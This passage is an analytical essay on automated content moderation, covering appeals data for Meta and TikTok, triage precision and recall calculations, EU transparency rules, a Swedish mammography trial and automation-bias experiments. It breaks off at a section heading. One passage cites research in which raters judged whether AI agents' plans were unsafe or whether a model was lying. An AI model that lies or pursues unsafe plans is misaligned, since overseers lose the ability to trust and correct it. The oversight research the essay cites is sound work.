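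Even so, the Centre found more than 1,000 posts that broke the platforms' own rules and stayed up after someone had reported them. Some were easy cases. After a Champions League match between Liverpool and Galatasaray in March 2026, the non-profit Vigilia Tech submitted hundreds of disputes about racist posts on Instagram, many of them comparing Black players to monkeys. The Centre reversed Meta's decision in all 20 cases it had examined. A current language model would probably recognise such a comparison, so the fault may lie in how Meta sorts its reports rather than in the model's judgement. The Centre makes a similar point about disputes from digiQ, a Slovak group, writing that the posts had either escaped the automated filters or never been assessed. Most of these disputes concerned hate speech in Slovak, and the Centre sided with digiQ in 84% of the cases it examined.

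The Centre also disagreed with 52% of the nearly 600 removals it could examine, so the platforms were wrongly removing posts as well as wrongly leaving them up. But its head stopped short of calling them systematically noncompliant with the law, Courthouse News reported. Users have won less often in the platforms' internal appeals. The European Commission says that platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions appealed since the law took effect.

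Account suspensions were the hardest decisions to check. Users sent the Centre more than 14,000 requests, of which just over 5,000 fell within its remit. In fewer than 150 of those, it received the evidence and reached a decision on the merits. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible cases. Sometimes platforms sent only the user's profile text, or said they could not find the post that led to the suspension. If Meta cannot find the post, its own staff cannot properly review the suspension either.

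When a platform sends no evidence, the Centre usually decides for the user by default, which it did more than 7,000 times across all types of dispute. Including these cases would raise its overall reversal rate from 59% to 88%, but the increase would reflect only how often evidence was missing. The Centre reversed 35% of the suspensions it could examine. That sample is small, and platforms may have found it easier to send evidence when their case was strong.

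TikTok had already lost many of its moderators by the period these results cover, and there are no earlier results to compare them with. Meta's results mostly predate the 2026 cuts, so they provide a baseline. If the Centre received similar disputes the following year, a higher reversal rate would suggest that Meta's moderation had become worse.

### Quality by type of content

The best evidence of improvement concerns nudity on Facebook. Meta reports that its prevalence fell from 0.10–0.11% of views at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, and credits language models with closing gaps in enforcement. But Meta was also starting to use AI to measure prevalence, so its method of measurement probably changed at the same time as its enforcement. The fall is large enough that I still expect some of it to be real, and Meta could find out how much by having people label the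 same sample.

Quality probably rose for scams and impersonation too. Meta says its AI stops 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details, all of which review teams had missed, and that user reports about the most impersonated celebrities fell by over 80%. The second result is more convincing because users, not Meta's software, decide what to report. In a wider test, views of ads with scams and other serious violations fell by 7%. Many scams still get through. Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with 36 of 45 decisions to leave suspected scams up, though these were again cases that someone had contested.

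The prevalence of violent and graphic content rose between the end of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, from 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21% on Facebook and from 0.09–0.10% to 0.14–0.15% on Instagram. Meta attributes the increase to world events. A few months earlier, when Facebook's figure had fallen from 0.19–0.20%, Meta credited changes to its detection technology. Both explanations may be correct, but prevalence alone doesn't show whether a change came from what people posted or from how well the platform found it.

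It is unclear whether hate speech has become more or less common. Meta says that prevalence stayed about the same in most areas, and the Appeals Centre's cases cannot show a trend. By the company's own figures for the EU in late 2025, the overall recall of automated moderation was 52% on Facebook and 73% on Instagram, so the software was missing a lot before the latest cuts. Misinformation is even harder to assess. Meta (2026) told a committee of the British Parliament that it cannot give prevalence figures for misinformation as it does for bullying.

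The handling of account bans is the part of the service that most likely got worse. The evidence that AI bans more innocent people is weak, but employees and users agree that it has become harder to get a wrong ban corrected, and Meta has cut the staff who used to correct these mistakes.

The overall share of removals that were correct did not fall. On Instagram it rose from just over 87% in the third quarter of 2025 to about 92% by mid-2026, and on Facebook it stayed at about 90% to 91%. This is evidence that AI review did not cause a general collapse in accuracy, but serious local failures could occur without changing the overall figures much. If 1% of Meta's removals are in one language and the share of those that are correct drops from 90% to 60%, the overall share falls by only 0.3 percentage points.

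The employees' claim about languages other than English could be tested, at least in Europe. Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram had reported precision and recall for all 24 official EU languages for the second half of 2025, before most of the switch to AI. Comparing these with the same figures for 2026 would show whether smaller languages did worse as AI replaced reviewers, provided that Meta measured them the same way both times.

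## How accurate automated triage has to be

Whether a platform's triage is good enough depends on its precision and recall, how many cases arrive, how many of them break the rules and how many people can review. Software that was adequate last year can therefore become inadequate even if its precision and recall stay the same.

### The triage calculation

Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 cases a day and 1% of them, or 10,000, break the rules. Software gives each case a score, sends those above a threshold to people and leaves the rest alone. The software has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, so it flags 9,000 violations and 49,500 harmless cases. About 15% of the flagged cases break the rules. People can review 60,000 cases a day, just enough for the 58,500 flagged. If they judge every flagged case correctly, the platform still misses 1,000 violations a day.

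With N for the number of cases, π for prevalence, r for recall and f for the false-positive rate, the formulas are:

flagged cases = N × [πr + (1 − π)f]

precision = πr ÷ [πr + (1 − π)f]

missed violations = Nπ(1 − r)

Most flagged cases are harmless because harmless cases outnumber violations by 99 to 1. If only 0.1% of cases broke the rules, fewer than 2% of the cases flagged by the same software would be violations.

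Suppose volume doubles and review capacity halves to 30,000 cases. The software would flag 117,000 cases at the old threshold, almost four times what reviewers can handle, so the platform has to use a stricter threshold. Assume this lowers recall to 70% and the false-positive rate to 0.8%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cases a day | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Violations | 10,000 | 20,000 |
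| Review capacity | 60,000 | 30,000 |
| Flagged cases | 58,500 | 29,840 |
| Violations found | 9,000 | 14,000 |
| Precision | 15% | 47% |
| Missed violations | 1,000 | 6,000 |

Missed violations rise sixfold. The higher volume alone would have added 1,000 a day, and the stricter threshold adds another 4,000. To catch those 4,000, reviewers would have to check the 87,160 cases that score between the two thresholds, or about 22 cases for each violation, compared with about two above the stricter threshold. If one person can judge 200 cases a day, the platform would need about 435 reviewers in addition to the 150 it has left.

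The alternative is better software. If C is the review capacity, the platform can keep a given recall only if

f ≤ (C/N − πr) ÷ (1 − π)

For 90% recall after the change, this gives (0.015 − 0.009) ÷ 0.99, or 0.6%. The software would have to catch the same share of violations as before while flagging about an eighth of the share of harmless cases. The requirement became stricter because the share of cases that people can review, C/N, fell from 6% to 1.5%. If volume doubled again, there would be 40,000 violations and only 30,000 reviews, so even perfect software could reach at most 75% recall if a person had to confirm every removal.

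Letting the software remove posts by itself avoids that limit but requires much greater accuracy. At the stricter threshold, 15,840 of the flagged cases are harmless. Checking them takes reviewers' time, but without review the software would wrongly remove them all. To reach 90% precision (roughly what Meta reports) at 70% recall, the software would need a false-positive rate below 0.08%, a tenth of the assumed rate.

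### Why the misses stay hidden

The change looks like a success to this platform's managers. Reviewers find 14,000 violations a day instead of 9,000, and nearly half of the cases they open are real violations. But reviewers don't see the 6,000 violations that the software misses, because they judge only what it flags. Users report only some of these, since someone has to see a post and take the trouble to report it.

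To estimate how many violations the software misses, the platform has to audit a random sample of the cases it dismissed. After the change, the software dismisses 1,970,160 cases a day, and about 0.3% of them are violations, so a sample of 1,000 would contain about three. If the audit found exactly three, the 95% confidence interval for the rate would be 0.06% to 0.87%, or between 1,200 and 17,200 missed violations a day. With 14,000 violations found, recall could be anywhere from about 45% to 92%, so the managers could not tell whether it had fallen from 90%.

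Finding no violations in a sample of dismissed cases is not very reassuring either. If a share p of the dismissed cases are violations, the chance that n random ones contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so finding none rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/n. For 1,000 cases that limit is 0.3%, or nearly 6,000 misses a day, which barely excludes a recall of 70%. To show that recall was at least 95%, staff would have to check about 8,000 dismissed cases and find no violations.

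The number of labels needed to estimate a rate p to within a fraction d of its value, with 95% confidence, is about

n = 1.96² × (1 − p) ÷ (d² × p)

To estimate the platform's rate of 0.3% to within a fifth, staff would have to label about 31,000 cases, slightly more than a full day's review capacity. This would narrow the estimate of recall to between 66% and 75%. Doing this once a month is practical, since it would take about 3.5% of reviewers' time. But a separate estimate for each of the EU's 24 official languages would take about 750,000 labels if misses were equally rare in all of them. Rarer violations require larger samples. Wei and colleagues calculate that a rate of 0.1% takes about 96,000 labels to estimate to within a fifth and 384,000 to within a tenth.

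Even a system with a high accuracy rate needs such an audit. Wei and colleagues built a simple keyword filter that correctly classified nearly 95% of 1.7 million comments from news sites but caught only 33% of the toxic ones.

### Sampling weighted by risk

A platform can learn more from the same number of labels by sampling more heavily where it expects violations. Wei and colleagues do this by sampling separately from groups of posts with similar classifier scores, a method called stratified sampling. The platform weights each group's result by the size of the group:

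estimated rate = Σₕ (Nₕ ÷ N) × pₕ

Here N is the number of dismissed cases, Nₕ is the number in group h, and pₕ is the share of violations in the sample from that group. The most efficient number of labels for each group is proportional to Nₕ × √(pₕ(1 − pₕ)), so a group gets more labels if it is large or if violations in it are fairly common. Staff don't know pₕ beforehand, so they first label a small pilot sample from every group.

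In the running example, the platform could put the 87,160 cases between the old and new thresholds in one group and the other 1,883,000 in a second. The first group contains 4,000 of the misses and the second contains 2,000. A random sample of 1,000 would include about 44 cases from the first group, but the formula assigns it 230. Each violation found in the first group then represents about 380 misses, and each one found in the second represents about 2,450. The estimate is about as precise as one from a simple random sample of 1,860 cases.

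That saving is typical of the method's best results. In Wei and colleagues' tests, stratified sampling reduced the number of labels needed by up to half on the news comments and by 15% to 42% on Reddit. Using 400 labels per forum, they also found that Reddit's politics forum had removed at most about 10% of personal attacks in comments, compared with 84% in a legal advice forum.

A bad classifier makes the method less efficient but does not bias the estimate, because people label every sampled case. This is true only if people label some cases from every group. Most of the violations turn up among high-scoring cases, but auditing only those would miss new insults that the classifier doesn't recognise and therefore scores low. Even if 770 labels from the low-scoring group turned up no violations, there could still be about 7,300 a day in that group.

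### What platforms must report in the EU

Article 15(1)(e) of the Digital Services Act requires online services to report indicators of accuracy and error for their automated systems. Article 42(2)(c) requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to break these indicators down by official language. Since July 2025, the templates in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) have required platforms to report accuracy, precision and recall for each type of automated system and explain how they calculated them. Platforms must also publish a measure of users' exposure to violating content, such as its share of views. Figures on the accuracy of human reviewers are optional, so the reports may not show whether software does better than the people it replaces.

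The regulation requires precision and recall figures "for automatically removed content". Precision can be calculated from removed content alone, but recall also depends on the violations that stayed up, and the regulation does not specify how platforms should look for them.

In March 2026, after the first reports in the new format appeared, the European Commission welcomed the chance to compare platforms and to check their reports against the EU's public database of moderation decisions (*Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity*, 2026). Trujillo and colleagues carried out such checks and found problems at all eight platforms they studied. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube gave accuracy figures by country instead of by language, and Pinterest gave neither. YouTube reported almost 30 million actions it had taken on its own initiative against user content under its terms,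 but the database contained only about 170,000.

The accuracy figures themselves are hard to compare, because platforms seem to have tested their software on very different material. If accuracy (A), precision (P) and recall (r) all come from the same cases, they reveal what share of those cases broke the rules:

π = (1 − A) ÷ [(1 − r) + r(1 − P)/P]

YouTube reported an accuracy of 98.9%, a precision of 86% and a recall of only 0.15% for user content. These figures imply that about 1.1% of the tested cases were violations, so software that flagged nothing would have had almost the same accuracy. X's figures, which include a recall of 98.7%, imply that 75% of its test cases were violations. TikTok's, which include a precision of 97.6%, imply 96%. Violations are far rarer among ordinary posts, so X and TikTok probably tested their software mainly on posts that people or software had already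 singled out. High recall on such posts does not measure how well the software finds violations that nobody noticed.

Snapchat's precision of 94%, recall of 95% and accuracy of 84% cannot all come from one set of cases. They may be averages across several systems or countries. If other platforms averaged their figures too, the calculated shares are only approximate.

### What appeals and user reports can prove

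Outsiders cannot run an audit of everything a platform dismissed, but the platform's own records can sometimes disprove its claims. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, work out how. All three work at Meta, and their paper is theoretical, with no data from the company. They use successful appeals to set a minimum for the number of wrong removals. If a platform reverses R of its D removals after looking at the same evidence under the same rule, it has conceded that at least R were wrong, so

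precision ≤ 1 − R/D

If a platform aims for 97% precision, makes a million removals and reverses 47,000, its precision is at most 95.3%, so it has missed its target. This holds even if people who appeal are unlike those who don't, because any wrong removals that nobody appealed would only lower precision further. The platform could have met its target only if more than 36% of the reversals were made for some reason other than error, for example because staff restored posts as a goodwill gesture.

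The reversals must also come from the removals that the target covers, so TikTok's worldwide reinstatements cannot disprove the precision it reported for the EU.

User reports limit recall in a similar way. If a platform correctly removed T posts and later confirmed, after reports, that it had wrongly left up another C, then

recall ≤ T ÷ (T + C)

T has to include violations removed by every route, or the limit will be too low. In the running example, the platform finds 14,000 violations a day. If reviewers also confirm 1,500 reports of posts that the software dismissed, recall is at most about 90%. The true figure is 70%, so the limit is loose, but it disproves a claim of 95%, for which about 740 confirmed reports would be enough.

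This check weakens when reviewers are scarce, because they also have to judge the reports. If the platform stops reading reports, C falls and its record looks better while its recall gets worse. Rejecting more appeals has the same effect on precision. Agarwal and colleagues therefore argue that a platform should have to explain a fall in either count rather than treat it as an improvement. Reviewers may also misread a rule the same way the software does and reject valid complaints. A platform therefore can't use these records to prove that it met a target, though they can still show that it missed one.

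Comparing appeals with the platform's own audit doesn't solve this problem. If the audit puts wrong removals at no more than 2% and appeals have already reversed 3%, at least one of the two records is faulty. But if moderation gets worse and the audit measures the decline correctly, the records still agree, so the comparison gives no warning.

European law doesn't require platforms to set a target in advance, so these checks have nothing to test. It also lets platforms define accuracy as the share of decisions not overturned on appeal, which a platform could raise by granting fewer appeals. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that platforms publish an error limit in advance for each market and policy area, and set it without reference to appeals. They acknowledge that a platform might choose a limit so high that it would never exceed it, and propose requiring it to publish the limit it uses for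 its internal goals. This would be a modest but useful addition to the law, though regulators would need access to internal documents to enforce it.

### Letting the software decide when to ask

A single threshold sends reviewers the cases most likely to be violations. It may be better to send them the cases where they would improve on the software's decision. Training software to make this choice is called learning to defer.

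Let p be the software's estimate of the probability that a post breaks a rule. If the software leaves the post up, the chance of a mistake is p, and if it removes the post, the chance is 1 − p. It takes the option with the lower risk. Let h be the chance that a reviewer would get the case wrong, and k the cost of the reviewer's time, measured in the same units as mistakes. The software should then refer the post to a person when

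min(p, 1 − p) > h + k

If h and k are both 5%, the software decides alone when p is below 10% or above 90%, and refers everything in between. When the platform loses reviewers, it has to raise k until the referrals fit the remaining capacity. If h stays at 5% and k rises to 15%, reviewers see only posts with a p between 20% and 80%. This version treats a wrong removal and a miss as equally bad, so a platform would add weights for posts such as death threats, where a miss is much worse.

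The software can learn from past decisions how reviewers' accuracy varies between types of case, as long as someone has established the right answers. For example, reviewers may be good at judging insults in their own language but do little better than chance at spotting stolen accounts. Referring every uncertain case to them would then waste their time on decisions they cannot improve.

The method depends on the estimate p, and overconfident software gets p wrong without referring the case. In the running example, 1,883,000 cases a day fall below even the old threshold, and 2,000 of them are violations. If the software's scores for these cases average 0.02%, they imply only about 380 violations. A platform that relied on the scores would refer none of these cases and underestimate the missed violations by a factor of about five. Language models that reason before answering are prone to this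 overconfidence. Averaging several runs, as Liu and colleagues did, helps when the runs disagree but not when they all make the same mistake. Developers can adjust the scores by comparing them with human labels, but only if the labels include cases that the software dismissed.

Even well-adjusted scores become unreliable when the material changes, a problem called drift. Suppose a tenth of the violations on the platform start to use a new insult that the software never flags. Recall falls from 70% to 63%, and misses rise from 6,000 to 7,400 a day. Reviewers receive 1,400 fewer cases a day, which could look like a decline in abuse. Retraining the software on the reviewers' decisions would not correct this, because they never see the posts with the new insult. The platform would have to learn about the insult from user reports or an audit of dismissed cases.

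Some users also change their behaviour deliberately. Someone who wants an abusive post to stay up can try different spellings from throwaway accounts until one works, and other people can copy it. Users can also attack the referral system by posting large amounts of borderline material. If reviewers can handle 30,000 posts a day, an extra 6,000 doubtful ones would take up a fifth of their time. Sending reviewers a small random share of low-scoring posts makes evasion less reliable, and the same posts can serve as the audit sample.

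### The Swedish breast-screening trial

The best controlled evidence on AI triage comes from MASAI, a trial of breast-cancer screening that enrolled almost 106,000 women at four sites in Sweden in 2021 and 2022. The trial randomly assigned half of the women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each woman's X-ray images, and half to screening with AI, in which software scored the images for cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read images with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. According to *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), radiologists could see the scores. The software also marked suspicious spots on images scoring 8 or more, and radiologists were supposed to display these marks only after examining the images themselves.

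| | With AI | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists supported by AI did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The main test was the rate of interval cancers, which screening may have missed and which doctors diagnose after a clear result and before the next screening, or within two years. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up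 to 20% higher than in standard screening, and the upper end of the interval, 18% higher, was within that limit.

The trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, because a difference of 11 cases could easily be due to chance. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announces fewer missed cancers in its headline, which is true of the count but suggests a firmer result than the trial produced. There is stronger evidence that screening with AI finds a larger share of cancers. This share, the trial's equivalent of recall, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a statistically significant difference. But radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers, and only 11 fewer appeared later. Some of the other additional cancers might have appeared after more than two years, and some might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the low-grade early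 tumours that would have added most clearly to overdiagnosis, which is reassuring.

The trial also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from triage. The software decided who got a second reading, but it also gave radiologists risk scores and marked suspicious spots, which may be why they found most of the additional cancers. Other ways of using AI produced smaller gains. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, describes a trial in which AI replaced one of two radiologists and the number of cancers found rose by 4%. In a Korean study where AI assisted a single radiologist, the increase was 14%.

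Several conditions made triage safer in MASAI than on a platform. A radiologist read every woman's images, so the software could withhold only the second reading, whereas nobody looks at the cases the software dismisses on the platform in the running example. Much of the saving in the Swedish trial also came from skipping second readings, which most moderated posts never get.

The researchers could count the missed cancers because biopsies showed which suspicious cases were cancer and the regional cancer registry recorded later diagnoses. Platforms have no similar record of missed insults, so they have to pay people to look for them. Of the 16 radiologists, 14 had more than five years' experience reading screening images. The radiologists called back only 39% of the women whose images the software put in its highest-risk category, so experienced people corrected many of its false alarms.

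Tumours also don't adapt to evade detection, and all the images came from one manufacturer's machines. Even under these stable conditions, only 7.2% of examinations got the top score, although the developers had calibrated the software to give it to about 10%. In Sweden this merely reduced the number of second readings, but an error of the same size in the other direction would have overloaded reviewers who had no time to spare.

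About 0.8% of the women in the AI group turned out to have cancer, close to the 1% of cases that break the rules in the running example. The whole screening process, including the radiologists, found 80.5% of the cancers and had a false-positive rate of 1.5%. Software that matched those rates would flag about 46,000 of the platform's two million daily cases, 1.5 times as many as its reviewers could judge.

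## Whether AI assistance makes reviewers more accurate

The triage calculations assumed that reviewers correctly judge every case they open. In practice reviewers make mistakes, and AI might help them make fewer by suggesting a verdict before they decide, gathering evidence and leaving the verdict to them, or commenting on a decision they have already made. Whether this assistance makes reviewers more accurate depends largely on what they do when the AI is wrong.

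### The average effect

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It compared results across tasks using Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

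Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people correctly spotted 55% of fake hotel reviews, the AI 73%, and people with AI 69%. On a bird identification task, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. They suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI.

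Tasks that involved choosing between fixed options, which is what most moderators do, showed losses (g = −0.27). Tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, showed an average gain (g = 0.19), but few experiments tested this and the gain could be due to chance. Showing people explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

Most of those experiments predate today's language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 results allowed the second comparison. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work. Combinations did better when people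 and AI handled different parts of a task. Explanations were now associated with larger gains over people working alone, perhaps because they persuade people to follow an AI that is usually right.

When a person must make the decision, for legal or other reasons, the relevant comparison is between reviewers with and without AI assistance, and AI usually helps. When the platform could let the software decide alone, the relevant comparison is between assisted reviewers and the software, which is less favourable to the reviewers. If Meta is right that its AI makes fewer mistakes than its most experienced reviewers, the averages suggest that letting reviewers overrule the AI would add more mistakes than it removed.

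### A suggested verdict

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls them errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the system did not flag.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast X-rays on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The radiologists rated these shares of the images correctly:

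| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the images right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The drop in accuracy may not be exactly this size in a hospital. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the researchers simulated the AI, and that its ten correct answers at the start had established its credibility. Diagnostic Imaging notes that nobody read the images without AI, so part of the drop could be due to harder images.

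*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compared nine readers' judgments of 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery), inexperienced readers reported no aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings without AI and 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers reported none in 19 of 30 readings both times. If moderators react the same way, wrong labels will mislead new recruits most.

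An AI's missed warnings can do as much harm as its false ones. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which readers typically found 71% of cancers, but only 39% when the AI wrongly indicated no cancer. In those cases, they also spent less time looking at the cancers.

Rejecting a suggestion can also take more work than accepting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an annotation experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort. A moderation screen that lets reviewers accept a label with one click but requires a written reason for changing it would therefore encourage them to leave mistakes in place, especially if they have quotas to meet.

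### Reasons, alternatives and opposing arguments

An explanation from the AI might help reviewers notice when its suggestion is wrong. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone, but can otherwise increase it. For example, a reviewer can quickly check whether a quotation appears in a post, but it is much harder to check a claim about what a slang word means to teenagers in another country.

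*Explainability and Hate Speech* (2024), a study of 25 Snapchat moderators, found that structured explanations made them faster. That is useful when reviewers are scarce, but people can also be fast because they accept the explanation without checking it.

Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, measured accuracy on a similar task. They asked 450 people in Germany to report illegal posts and choose the law that each post broke. One group saw a single suggestion with a reason. Another saw arguments for and against several laws, and a third had no AI. Each person with AI received correct advice on one illegal post and wrong advice on another. These are the shares who chose the right law:

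| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One suggestion with a reason | 86.7% | 46.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 82.0% | 74.0% |

On these figures, the single suggestion gives more correct answers overall if the AI is wrong less than about 14% of the time, and the opposing arguments do better if it is wrong more often. The difference in accuracy when the AI was right could be due to chance, so the true break-even point may be lower. Participants took longer with the opposing arguments, a median of 236 seconds against 204 with the single suggestion. A platform short of reviewers would therefore be tempted to show a single suggestion, even though this leaves reviewers less able to catch the AI's mistakes. However, the participants were ordinary users, and professional moderators may be harder to mislead.

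Showing reviewers several possible AI answers doesn't always make them more accurate. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was lying. Without help, the most common answer among three raters was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Anthropic's Sonnet model. When raters saw up to three possible answers from the AI, in random order and each with a short reason, their most common answer was right 61.7% of the time.

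The similar totals conceal a large change. Splitting them by whether Sonnet itself was right gives:

without AI: 0.653 × 76.2% + 0.347 × 36.7% = 62.5%

with AI: 0.653 × 83.5% + 0.347 × 20.6% = 61.7%

With AI assistance, the committees did better where the AI was right and much worse where it was wrong. They would have corrected about 500 of its mistakes without its help, but only about 280 with it. The right answer was often on the AI's list of answers. On a set of questions about lying models, when the AI's top answer was wrong but another listed answer was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time.

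Shi and colleagues did not design the comparison to prove cause and effect, and they deliberately chose questions that are difficult for AI. But reviewers are valuable to an automated system mainly because they correct its mistakes, and an overall accuracy score can hide the loss of that ability.

### Evidence without a verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this design at Google DeepMind. Raters judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. Individual raters got 75.1% right, a majority vote got 80.6%, and an AI that could search the web got 87.7%.

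The researchers ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, the AI got 60.5% right and the human majority got 71.3%. Letting people decide those sentences and the AI decide the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Deferring to people worked here, but it depends on a good confidence score. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of data, people, models and confidence measures. Even the best rule for dividing cases between the person and the AI in each combination averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better of the two.

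Jain and colleagues then tested nine kinds of help on separate groups of raters. On the 280 difficult sentences, only one kind significantly improved individual accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. Raters given this help saw search results and selected quotations, but not the AI's reasoning or verdict. The evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences where the AI's hidden verdict was right, and raters did no worse than without help where the verdict was wrong.

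Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were 86% accurate when the AI was right. But they did worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong, which cancelled the gain. Another group saw two AI arguments for opposite verdicts, which neither raised nor lowered their accuracy.

When the raters were given evidence, the combined system reached 91.3%. Part of that improvement may have come from practice, because the researchers compared these ratings with unassisted ones from an earlier round, and some raters could have taken part in both. In a still later round, unassisted raters got 82.7% of all the sentences right, up from 75.1%. Evidence no longer helped them, and showing them the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. A design that helps beginners may hinder experienced reviewers, so a platform should test assistance on its own experienced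 staff.

For the insult about a classmate, the software could show the reviewer earlier messages between the two students without labeling the insult "bullying". The reviewer may still guess the software's verdict and look for confirmation of it. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had people check long GPT-4 answers by searching online. Participants' confidence in the answers rose after the search, even when the answers were wrong. They had seen the answers before searching, so they had something to confirm.

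### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who decides before seeing the AI's advice has an independent opinion to compare with it. *Trusting the Tool* summarises earlier research which found that this order reduces over-reliance. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants identified an object, saw advice and could then change their answer. Members of the public switched to wrong advice in 9.0% of cases, and participants from the US Military Academy at West Point in 3.9%. Both rates are low, but all of these participants decided first, so the rates don't show how much the order helped.

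Recchia and colleagues found less reason for optimism. They asked 192 people to estimate which of two answers was right, talk to GPT-4 and then estimate again. The participants knew that the model was usually right. Half of them read its arguments for both answers before the conversation, which improved their accuracy when the model was wrong, but not overall. The researchers also reanalyzed the question-answering data of Bowman and colleagues. On factual questions, people who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Much of the benefit of assistance in that data could have come from people answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest.

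Even when an AI is good at finding flaws, a human reviewer using it may not improve on its results. OpenAI's CriticGPT, a model that points out flaws in another model's work, did better than individual people, but Jain and colleagues note that people using it did no better than the model alone.

If reviewers must judge every case fully before seeing the AI's answer, the AI cannot save them any of that work. A platform with few reviewers could require them to judge first only in severe cases and in a random sample of the others.

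### Why rare errors are easy to miss

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with a simulated baggage search. When they reduced the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Searchers who rarely find anything stop looking sooner and need stronger evidence before they report a target.

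Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 X-rays with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal breast screening over nine months. About 1% of all the images showed cancer, and radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 images in one session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. They knew the second session was an experiment, so rarity may not explain the whole difference.

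Triage can reduce this problem. On the platform in the running example, 1% of posts break a rule, but violations make up 15% of the cases flagged at the original threshold and 47% at the stricter one. Reviewers who see violations in nearly half of their cases should miss fewer than those who read posts at random. A queue can also contain too many violations. Schneier's *The Limits of Visual Inspection* quotes an experiment in which searchers raised more false alarms when 98% of bags contained a target. In moderation, this would mean approving more wrong removals.

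One kind of violation can also be rare in a queue where violations overall are common. Players of a baggage-screening game found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Moderators who see insults all day may likewise overlook a rare coded threat.

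Asking reviewers to confirm the AI's decisions has the opposite effect from triage, because they are now looking for the AI's mistakes, which are rare. If the AI is right 96% of the time, only 4% of cases contain a mistake. As the AI becomes more accurate, its mistakes become rarer and reviewers are likely to miss a larger share of them.

Audits have the same weakness. In the running example, about 0.3% of the cases that the software dismisses are violations. If auditors miss 30% of them, as the radiologists did with cancers, the platform will estimate 4,200 missed violations a day instead of 6,000, and a recall of 77% instead of 70%. These experiments all used images, so the effect may not be equally large when people judge the meaning of a post.

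### A reviewer who accepts 95% of suggestions

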